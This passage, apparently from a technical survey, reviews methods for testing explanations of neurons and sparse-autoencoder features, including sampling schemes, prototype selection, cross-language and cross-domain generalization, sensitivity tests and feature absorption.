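The sampling scheme should therefore depend on the claim. Top examples are enough to explain what an unusually strong activation means. Random examples suit a claim about everything that activates the feature, because the recall bounds apply to them directly. Quantile sampling also shows at what strength an explanation stops working. If a monitoring system will react only above some threshold, it makes sense to sample at random from the activations above that threshold.

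### Explaining the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng also proposed explanations that cover every level of activation. SigLIP, an image-text model, estimates how likely each concept in a long list is to be present in each image. A regression then predicts the neuron's activation from these estimates, and a greedy search cuts the formula down to at most ten concepts. For one neuron, the formula begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Methods that used only the top images missed that this neuron also responds to dogs and similar animals at lower activations.

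To test an explanation, they had a different SigLIP model predict the neuron's activation on 10,000 new images. For ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real values, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, which they describe as looking only at the top 100 images. Some of that gain comes from the length of the formulas, which contained nearly five concepts on average, while CLIP-Dissect gives one. When a later comparison limited both methods to a single concept, the correlations were 0.24 for the formulas and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect.

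That comparison was the first step of a larger study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, in which people evaluated the explanations. They used five methods to explain each of 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B/16, a classifier with a different architecture, which gave 1,000 pairs of neuron and explanation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the named concept. Each pair had 90 images and two raters per image. The score was the correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset.

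Ninety random images would rarely contain a rare concept, so the team picked images more often when the neuron fired strongly and SigLIP rated the concept as likely to be present. To correct for this bias, they weighted each answer by p/q, where p is the chance of drawing the image at random and q is its chance under their sampling method. This technique, called importance sampling, needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. Raters erred about 13% of the time, and modeling that error statistically cut the cost by another factor of five. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. Tests that mix top and random excerpts also oversample strong activations to save money, but they usually omit the p/q correction, which biases the score, as Paulo and colleagues note.

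The model of rater error requires a starting probability that the concept is present. The table shows the results with this probability set to 1% for every image, so that SigLIP's output does not affect the labels.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
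| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations performed best because it was the only method built to explain the entire range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which rely on language models, often gave descriptions too specific to cover weaker activations.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the ranking suggests. On each model, the lead over the runner-up is only about 1.2 standard errors if the averages are treated as independent. The methods also use different concept lists and underlying models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of activation range. When SigLIP's estimates were the starting guess, the lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 nearly doubled, which may reflect the use of SigLIP on both sides.

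INVERT chooses labels by AUROC over all images, but AUROC does not penalise a label for leaving activations unexplained. A concept that appears in only ten images gets a nearly perfect score if those ten activate the feature most strongly. Using every image is therefore not enough if the measure ignores recall. Oikarinen and colleagues add that language-model methods might do better on SAE features, which tend to have one meaning and so are better suited to explanation from top examples.

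### Prototypes and criticisms

Quantile sampling spreads the examples over levels of activation, but it can still represent two contexts unequally when both activate the feature equally strongly. A more direct approach is to choose examples that resemble the whole collection. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents a method for datasets in general. The method selects *prototypes*, which together resemble the data as closely as possible, and then *criticisms*, which show what the prototypes leave out.

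The method needs a kernel k(x, y), a similarity that is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. For n items and a set S of m prototypes, it tries to minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term depends only on the data. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many items, and the last penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

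Suppose the "don't stop" feature also fires after "won't", and ten activating texts contain "don't stop" six times, "can't stop" three times and "won't stop" once. Let k be 1 for two texts with the same phrase and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of squared differences between each phrase's share of the data and its share of the prototypes. Top sampling is likely to pick three "don't stop" texts, which give (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Two "don't stop" texts and one "can't stop" text give 0.016, the lowest value possible with three prototypes.

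Trying every set is too slow for large datasets, so the method adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that lowers MMD² most. In this example it picks "don't stop", then "can't stop", then "don't stop" again, which is the best set. In general, it may not find the best set. Slides on the paper's mathematics (Jitkrittum, 2017) give conditions that guarantee the search at least 63% of the best value of an equivalent objective. With 1,000 items, the conditions require the similarity between any two different items to be below about one billionth, so for realistic kernels the search is a heuristic.

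The method chooses criticisms using the *witness function*, which is an item's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. In the example, it is −0.07 for "don't stop", −0.03 for "can't stop" and +0.1 for "won't stop". The method favors values furthest from zero, with a bonus for variety, so the first criticism is the "won't stop" text. Including it with the three prototypes would give an explainer both the typical cases and one that a description of them would miss.

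Kim and colleagues tested this on four people, who had to assign a new animal picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with the same number of random pictures. With four participants and standard deviations of 20 to 41 points, the gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

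The closest later application to model features is *TraNCE* (2025), which uses the MMD search to pick prototype images for concepts extracted from inside an image classifier. There seems to be no published test of the search on SAE features in language models. Such a test would need a kernel that scores how similar two texts are, probably built from another language model, and the prototypes would be only as good as those similarity scores.

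Language model researchers have used clustering instead. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the text segments that activate a neuron so each group can have its own explanation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received labels for quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

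The best of PRISM's five labels had an average AUROC of 0.85 on GPT-2 XL neurons, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. But choosing the best of five labels favors PRISM. When the clusters consisted of random sentences, the best of the five labels still scored 0.68, so the fairer comparison is 0.85 with 0.68. PRISM's lead disappeared on SAE features, where its best label scored 0.57 for GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for Gemma Scope, while a rival method with one description per feature scored 0.57 and 0.58.

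## Does an explanation drawn from one body of text hold on another?

Quantile sampling, prototypes and clustering all pick examples from an existing collection of text, so they cannot find contexts missing from that collection. A feature description based on English news articles may be accurate for English news but wrong for forum posts, computer code or Serbian.

### The BERT illusion

This worry goes back to research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated a given neuron. Two datasets came from language-understanding tests (pairs of questions from the website Quora, and questions paired with sentences that may answer them), and the others were Wikipedia and a collection of books. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often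 shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different one. Neuron 221, for example, seemed to detect something different in each dataset.

Because people find patterns easily, the annotators searched lists of sentences without knowing where each list came from. Across the four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who looked at only one dataset might well have found one clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it. Linear combinations of neurons had the same problem, so choosing a different direction does not solve it by itself.

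Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the text, because common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is m + d, where m measures how much a text is about music and d how full of dates it is. In a collection of concert reviews, m runs from 0 to 10 and d stays below 1, while in a collection of local histories the ranges are swapped. The top reviews are then all about music and the top histories are all full of dates, which suggests the label "music" for one collection and "dates" for the other. Each label will also do well on other strongly activating excerpts from its own collection.

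The other cause they give is the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, so the few sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent anything.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper about a different interpretability illusion, attributes the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity", that is, to neurons having several meanings. The made-up neuron also fits this diagnosis, since it responds to both music and dates. Reading only the top activations matters less here. A sample from the whole activation range of the reviews would include some faint responses to dates but could not include a strong one, because no review has enough dates.

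*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, recommends that the test data not overlap with the data behind the explanation. But new text from the same source won't reveal that a label fails on other kinds of text. If the label "music" came from concert reviews, a thousand unseen concert reviews would still support it.

A mixed corpus helps, but it does not guarantee a mixed list of top examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. Each set of top examples came from at least two of those collections, which the paper offers as a reason to think it avoided the illusion. Two is a low minimum, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. For example, if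 the made-up neuron reached 10 on reviews and only 8 on histories, the top of a combined ranking would contain only reviews. Drawing a separate set of examples from each collection avoids this.

SAE features usually have fewer meanings than neurons, so they should largely avoid the problem if its only cause is that neurons have several meanings. Two studies can be used to check this, one by changing the language of a text and the other by changing the type of question.

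### One language in two scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features labelled for a concept still fire when the same content appears in another language or script. The study used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert one into the other exactly, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script. Earlier work had changed script by romanising other languages, but models rarely see romanised text, so it is hard to separate the effect of the script from the effect of unfamiliar input.

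Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a set of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, children's educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts in all. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers then checked the results, accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones unchanged, and corrected the rest.

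Karne used Gemma-3-27B and SAEs with 16,384 features from Gemma Scope 2. For each text, Karne recorded which features were active on the last token, then compared the sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, same sentence | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
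| Serbian and Russian, same sentence, both Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.39 means they share 56% of their features, and an index of 0.13 means they share 23%. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages, so it makes sense to ask whether their labels also hold across languages.

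To find such features, Karne kept every pair of feature and sentence in which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These texts differ in script, language and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably tracks something in the content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written them from top-activating examples. Another language model then discarded about a third of the labels, mostly because they described surface form, such as particular tokens, instead of content. (Keeping them made little difference to the results.)

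The miss rate for a rendering c of a sentence is the share of the remaining pairs in which the feature stays off:

miss rate(c) = P(a(c) = 0 | a(English original) > 0 and a(Russian paraphrase) > 0)

Neuronpedia had labels for four of the model's 62 layers. The table gives the miss rates in percent.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
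| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 40, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Features labelled "mice" and "musical instruments" in the same layer had similar gaps. The overall pattern also appeared when a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the labels, and in smaller versions of Gemma 3. In the deepest layer tested of the 1-billion-parameter version, features missed 5.9% of English paraphrases and 58.2% of Serbian Cyrillic sentences.

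The features still distinguished related sentences from unrelated ones in Serbian. At layer 53, they stayed off for 35% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences whose content they had responded to in English and Russian, compared with 96% of unrelated ones. An auditor relying on the "Olympic athletes" label would still be badly misled about coverage, because the label doesn't show that the feature is less reliable in one alphabet than another.

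Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most in training. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, Russian for 6–7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian use is in Latin script. The average miss rates follow the same order, but with only four language forms, other differences could also explain the pattern. For instance, Serbian Cyrillic takes about 2.3 tokens per word and Serbian Latin 2.0. Karne found that the difference in token counts explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts, but that calculation averages over all layers and concerns whole sets of features, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on misses at layer 53.

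### How much of the gap is the label's fault?

The selection of features favours English and Russian. Every feature in the test had already fired on another wording of the same sentence in each of those languages, but none had to fire on Serbian text. If Karne had selected features that fire on both Serbian scripts, English might have done worse. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable because neither was used to select features. If anything, using Russian should have favoured Cyrillic, but at layer 53 the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times that for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

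Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples, so most of the labels were not simply bad. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. Its failure to fire on the Serbian Cyrillic version doesn't contradict the label, because the label gives little reason to expect it to fire on that sentence in any language.

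The miss rate therefore mixes precision errors in the label, where the concept is present but the feature stays off, with recall errors, where the feature fires in English and Russian although the concept is absent. The recall errors exist before any Serbian text is considered. Separating the two would require the same inspection of sentences on which the feature did fire. If the concept were present in 58% of those as well, the 34.6% miss rate would also hold for sentences that fit the label. If it were present in 90%, that rate would be about 25%. Both figures are rough because one person judged the 60 cases and knew which script each miss came from.

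This study reads features only at the last token, so a miss doesn't show that the feature was off throughout the sentence. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, may have fired on the Serbian word for "skier" and switched off before the end. Karne chose the last token because it separated related from unrelated sentences better than averaging over tokens or taking the maximum, but the miss rates might be different if firing anywhere in the sentence counted.

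It is also possible that a related feature fired instead. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in a collection of hand-labelled SAE features, 82.1% share their label with at least one other feature and 40.3% with at least nine. Some of these features are in different layers, so the figures don't show how often a substitute is available in the same layer. Still, a model that doesn't activate one "political leaders" feature in Serbian Cyrillic may activate another. In that case, the first feature's failure to activate wouldn't show that the model doesn't understand the text, but a monitoring system that watches only that feature would still miss it.

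Karne proposes that labelling systems draw top examples from several languages and flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea. The study also did not vary the number of examples used to produce each label.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Translation leaves the content of a text alone. In many practical cases the content changes too, and only a more abstract property stays the same. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied one such property, whether a question can be answered from the information given, using two layers of Google's Gemma 2. They used five datasets:

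- SQuAD: questions about a passage that may or may not contain the answer.
- IDK: questions in the style of SQuAD, with shorter passages.
- BoolQ: yes/no questions, some of them paired with the wrong passage.
- Equations: calculations in which a variable may have no value.
- Celebrities: questions about the age of a person who is either a well-known actor or an invented name.

They searched the 131,000 features of an SAE for the ones whose activation best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 SQuAD examples, then tested the best features on the other datasets. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the same examples. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations, so it can fit the data far more freely than a single feature can.

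On unseen SQuAD questions at layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. With 1,800 test questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so sampling error can't explain large drops elsewhere.

SAE features and probes both transferred unevenly. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. Performance on BoolQ was poor. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that SAE features ranged from almost random to better than the probes. The probes also varied a good deal with their training examples, so this unevenness doesn't show that SAEs are uniquely fragile. Using more SAE features, up to five, improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

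Changing the instructions around the SQuAD questions had little effect on either method. A researcher who tested only reworded prompts would have concluded that the features were robust.

Good features did exist for each dataset. When Heindrich and colleagues searched within a dataset, they found features with more than 80% accuracy on it, but at layer 20 the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones that the SQuAD search had picked. They conclude that the standard search fails to find features that generalise. There is another possibility, which is that "answerability" is a category that people use and the model doesn't. Noticing that a name is unfamiliar and noticing that a variable has no value are quite different tasks, and a model could handle them with separate features. In that case, a label such as "unanswerable questions" would be wrong for all of them,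 although it would fit each one in its own dataset. (Heindrich and colleagues tested features against datasets and did not test written labels.)

Superposition is one reason a detector can work in one domain and fail in another. Suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional space, with directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Only the first two occur in the training text, and a linear probe has to detect the first. The weights (1, 1/√3) do this perfectly, giving 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, but they give −1 for w₃. If the first and third concepts occur together at equal strength in a new domain, the probe's output is 1 − 1 = 0, so it misses the first concept.

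*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies a harder version of this problem, in which every concept is familiar and only the combination is new. Of three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. Both linear probes and SAEs can fail on such data when there are more concepts than dimensions. Sparse coding solves for a small set of concepts separately on each input, instead of using one fixed encoder, and it recovers them. The same kind of failure could explain why features and probes both transferred unevenly in the answerability study, but nobody has shown that it does.

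Other results are more encouraging. Heindrich and colleagues mention earlier work on detecting text about bioweapons, in which SAE features carried over well to other languages in some settings, but they note that this task depends mostly on vocabulary. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers built on the original activations. However, those classifiers combine many features and can do well even if individual features behave differently in the new images, so their performance doesn't show that an explanation of a single feature still holds.

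### Domain-specific feature or failed explanation?

A feature that stops matching its label in a new domain may still be consistent but narrower than the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing between concepts that a direction represents globally, those it represents only within one dataset, and those it represents only locally, in a small region of the activations. A concept that holds only within one dataset is still a real finding if the explanation names the dataset.

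Suppose researchers label a feature "requests for a refund" after reading customer-service emails, and it then stays off for a refund request in a novel. That one observation fits several kinds of feature, so they need to vary the pattern and the domain separately:

| Kind of feature | Email, refund request | Email, no request | Novel, refund request | Novel, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requests in general | on | off | on | off |
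| Refund requests in emails | on | off | off | off |
| Customer-service emails | on | on | off | off |
| Refund requests in emails, plus something else | on | off | off | sometimes on |

Adding "in customer-service emails" corrects the label for a feature of the second kind. A feature that fires on customer-service emails in general needs a new label, because the original one described something that just happened to occur in those emails. The last row is the BERT illusion. Detecting it requires searching novels for whatever activates the feature, since a test based on the old label would only show that the feature stays off.

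The texts must differ only in what the researchers mean to vary, and they must actually contain the pattern. Karne's manual check shows that the second condition is easy to overlook. A claim of specificity is also worth confirming on new text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) does this for language by counting how often each language's features fire on a passage, over all tokens and layers, and predicting the language with the highest count. Correct predictions show that the features together identify the language, though any one of them may still be unreliable.

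The test also needs enough texts for each feature. If a feature stays off on 59 independent refund requests from novels, its firing rate on such requests is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. At layer 53, Karne's data has 1,392 pairs for 555 features, or about 2.5 sentences per feature, which is too few to show much about any one feature. The 34.6% miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic could mean that about a third of the features never fire on Serbian Cyrillic, or that every feature misses about a third of the sentences. A narrower label such as "political leaders, except in Serbian Cyrillic" would fix the first problem but not the second, because describing a feature's domain differently doesn't make the feature more reliable.

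## Does the feature respond to everything its explanation names?

A feature can also miss inputs in the same language and kind of text as its examples. Suppose two features fire only on harmful requests. The first fires on all of them and the second on a random fifth. The activating examples of both features are all harmful requests, so a reader can't use them to tell the features apart. A search for activating inputs never returns the requests the second feature misses.

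To find the cases a feature misses, researchers need texts that contain the concept whether or not the feature fires on them. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, started with four SAE features that Anthropic had showcased in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each feature's concept. Three concepts appeared often enough to study: brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The features for these concepts mostly did not fire on snippets where their concept was present, even highly relevant ones. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage rated 10 about nerve fibres that fail to grow through a scar.

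Some of these misses may occur because the label is too broad. Turner and colleagues found other features that fired where the brain sciences feature was off, including one that favours text very close to the word "brain". If several features share the topic, "brain sciences" is too broad a label for any one of them. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that a neuron labelled for days of the week missed days that did not have "on" in front of them. A better label could have mentioned the "on". But no label could specify which harmful requests activate the feature that fires on a random fifth of them.

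### Testing a feature without its explanation

Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the feature's own unreliability by leaving the explanation out. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect 15 activating excerpts from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong activations.
2. Show the excerpts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked. Ask it for ten new texts that keep whatever the excerpts have in common and vary only in the ways the excerpts vary.
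3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of texts on which it fires.

For a feature that fires on "watermelon", the language model would write ten new passages that mention watermelons. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

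High sensitivity on this test doesn't mean the label is right. All 15 examples of the "don't stop" feature would contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so the new texts would too, and the feature would fire on all ten. Its sensitivity would be 1 even if its label were just "stop". Low sensitivity is more informative, because it means the feature doesn't fire on texts much like its best examples.

Tian and colleagues ran the test on an SAE with 1 million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They picked 10,000 features at random, and 2,061 passed their filters. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model given the explanation could predict very well where the feature fires. Most features did well on sensitivity, but 82 of the 1,347 (6%) scored 0.5 or less, including 23 that scored 0.2 or less. Eight of those 23 did not fire on any of their ten texts.

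Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. If a feature fires on five of the ten, its true sensitivity could be as high as 0.78, and if it fires on two, as high as 0.51 (one-sided 95% bounds, assuming the texts are independent). Some of the 82 may therefore be better than they look, but the 23 are probably unreliable.

The new texts could also have been poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature. The annotators judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of 24 genuine activating texts indistinguishable, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

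A text can look right to a person but differ in a way that affects whether the feature fires, such as the position of the key word. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, and failures were more common when this lead-in was short. Tian and colleagues think short lead-ins may explain three of the eight features that never fired.

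The results also cover a selected group of features, because Tian and colleagues filtered out rare features and then those that often failed to fire on their own shortened examples. They sampled 2,500 features from each of the widest SAEs. On average, 2,278 reached the second filter, which excluded 79% of them and left 485. Rarity can therefore explain the exclusion of at most 9% of the sample. Many of the excluded features probably depend on more context than the shortened excerpts contain.

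Among the features that remained, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with 1 million. Among SAEs with the same number of features, it was higher in those that activate more features per token. Both trends held when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of firing rates. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave poor sensitivity as one reason they doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability.

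### Competition near the cutoff

In some SAEs, a feature can switch off because other features score higher. A TopK SAE computes a score for every feature, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 2.1, 0.40 and 0.38, so only the first three features are active. If someone rewords the input and the last two scores become 0.39 and 0.42, the third feature switches off, although its score has hardly changed.

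*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this mechanism in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who tested neuron explanations.) GPT-4o paraphrased ordinary sentences, and people checked that the meaning had survived. Sensitivity was the share of features active on the original sentence that stayed active on the paraphrase. The study grouped features by how often they fire. Rare features fire on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, medium features on 5% to 50%, and common features on at least half.

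Researchers often raise the number of features and k together, so Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 15 points as k rose, while width made almost no difference. The SAEs with higher k also reproduced the model's activations more accurately, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have chosen those with lower sensitivity.

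Scores near the cutoff were also closer together at larger k. The share of texts in which the kth and next scores differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% at k = 32 to 54% at k = 128. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues sorted active features into eight equal groups by distance from the cutoff, 94% of the closest group dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of the furthest.

One of the paper's examples is a feature that ranked 128th, the last place in the top 128, on a sentence about the band BIGBANG transcending language. It fell to 155th on a paraphrase about the band surpassing language barriers. But according to the paper, many features in this set of examples had negative scores to begin with, so they were in the top 128 without being active.

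This warning points to a limit of the crowding account. At high k, the kth score is often negative, so every feature with a positive score keeps its place. If a feature turns off in such a text, its own score has dropped to zero or below. A simpler explanation may be that a larger k lets in weaker activations, which are the easiest to lose. k also affects which features count as rare, since an SAE that activates more features per token can move some from below 0.5% into the rare band and others out of it. Part of the 15-point fall could therefore come from comparing different features.

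Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. They gave the SAE pairs of texts, x and its paraphrase x′, and added a penalty for each feature i that was active on x:

penalty = max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

Here aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B(x′) is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, and γ is a small margin (0.01). The penalty is zero if the feature still scores clearly higher than the features that might replace it. Widening the gap at the cutoff for every text had lowered rare-feature sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

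The targeted penalty raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.707 on the 148 text pairs used to choose its settings. On 1,712 held-out pairs, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 points, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The held-out gain is the fairer estimate because the first gain comes from the best of 16 settings. Without the penalty, the SAEs scored 12 points lower on the held-out pairs than on the first set, so the absolute level depends heavily on the choice of texts. On the texts used for model selection, the same penalty raised sensitivity by 1.7 points in a Qwen model and lowered it by 0.8 in a Gemma model.

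The gain looks less impressive when compared with a control on unrelated texts. Before the repair, rare features that were active on a text stayed active on 69% of its paraphrases, but they were also active on 45% of paraphrases of *other* texts. The repair raised these figures to 75.5% and 50.7%, so most of the improvement may come from features that activate more readily on all texts. The high rate on unrelated texts probably has to do with the study averaging the activations of all of a text's tokens into one vector. This average may activate features that respond to what most texts share.

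### Are rare features less reliable?

Tian and colleagues found almost no relation between a feature's sensitivity and how often it fires (a correlation of −0.06). The two studies also found opposite effects of the number of active features, and only Tian and colleagues found that width mattered much:

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | new texts modelled on mostly top examples | paraphrases of texts on which the feature was active |
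| Firing rate | about 0.01% of tokens for the average feature | 0.5–5% for "rare" features |
| Wider SAE | lower sensitivity | little change |
| More active features | higher sensitivity | lower sensitivity for rare features |

"Rare" means very different things in the two studies. The SAE in which Tian and colleagues measured the correlation activates about 107 of its 1 million features on each token, so the average feature fires on roughly one token in 10,000. A feature at the bottom of the 2026 study's rare band fires about 50 times as often as that. That study left out rarer features, which made up 8,758 of the 11,892 features that ever fired in one of its main SAEs. Neither study supports a claim about features that fire only a few times in millions of tokens.

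The 2026 data don't show a steady relation with frequency either. Common features almost always survived paraphrasing, but that SAE had only 24 of them. Medium features were slightly more reliable than rare ones in the main experiment, which used 10 million tokens of training data. In SAEs trained on 1 million tokens, medium features were less reliable, at 0.661 against 0.748 for rare ones at the largest width. With this pattern, a correlation across all features could easily be near zero.

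The SAE designs also differ. Tian and colleagues mainly studied JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own fixed threshold and doesn't compete with other features to be active. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because their smaller comparison of seven designs included TopK SAEs and found the same general trends. Distance from the threshold also matters without competition. In a JumpReLU SAE that Huang, Jiang and colleagues checked, 62% of the activations closest to the threshold disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5% of those furthest above it.

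The choice of test texts probably matters more. Tian and colleagues' texts imitate ones that activate the feature strongly, usually far above any cutoff, so a small change in wording is unlikely to switch the feature off. The paraphrase test also includes weak activations, and a higher k adds more of them. Paraphrasing can also remove what a feature responds to. If "don't stop" becomes "keep going", the "don't stop" feature should turn off, so this shouldn't count as a failure. Running both tests on the same SAE, with features matched for firing rate and activation strength, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the texts.

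### Feature absorption

One cause of missed inputs that doesn't involve weak scores is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off where a more specific feature fires. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the standard example in an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where a second feature that fires on variants of the word is active instead.

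The second feature also carries the information about the first letter. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they removed the part of its direction that points towards "starts with S", switching it off had no significant effect.

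SAEs learn this arrangement because training rewards them for using few active features. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + h, where s is the direction for "starts with S", h is the direction for whatever is specific to "short", and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE can reproduce this activation with two features, one for s and one for h. It can also use a single feature that combines both directions and leave the feature for s off. Both solutions are exact, but the second needs only one active feature. If the penalty is on total activation and every feature's direction has length 1, the penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

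Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which one concept was present in 25% of inputs and another in 5%. When the two concepts were independent, the SAE learned both correctly. When the rarer concept occurred only together with the more common one, the feature for the common concept did not fire whenever the feature for the rarer one did. It therefore missed a fifth of its concept's occurrences, although the SAE had a feature available for each concept.

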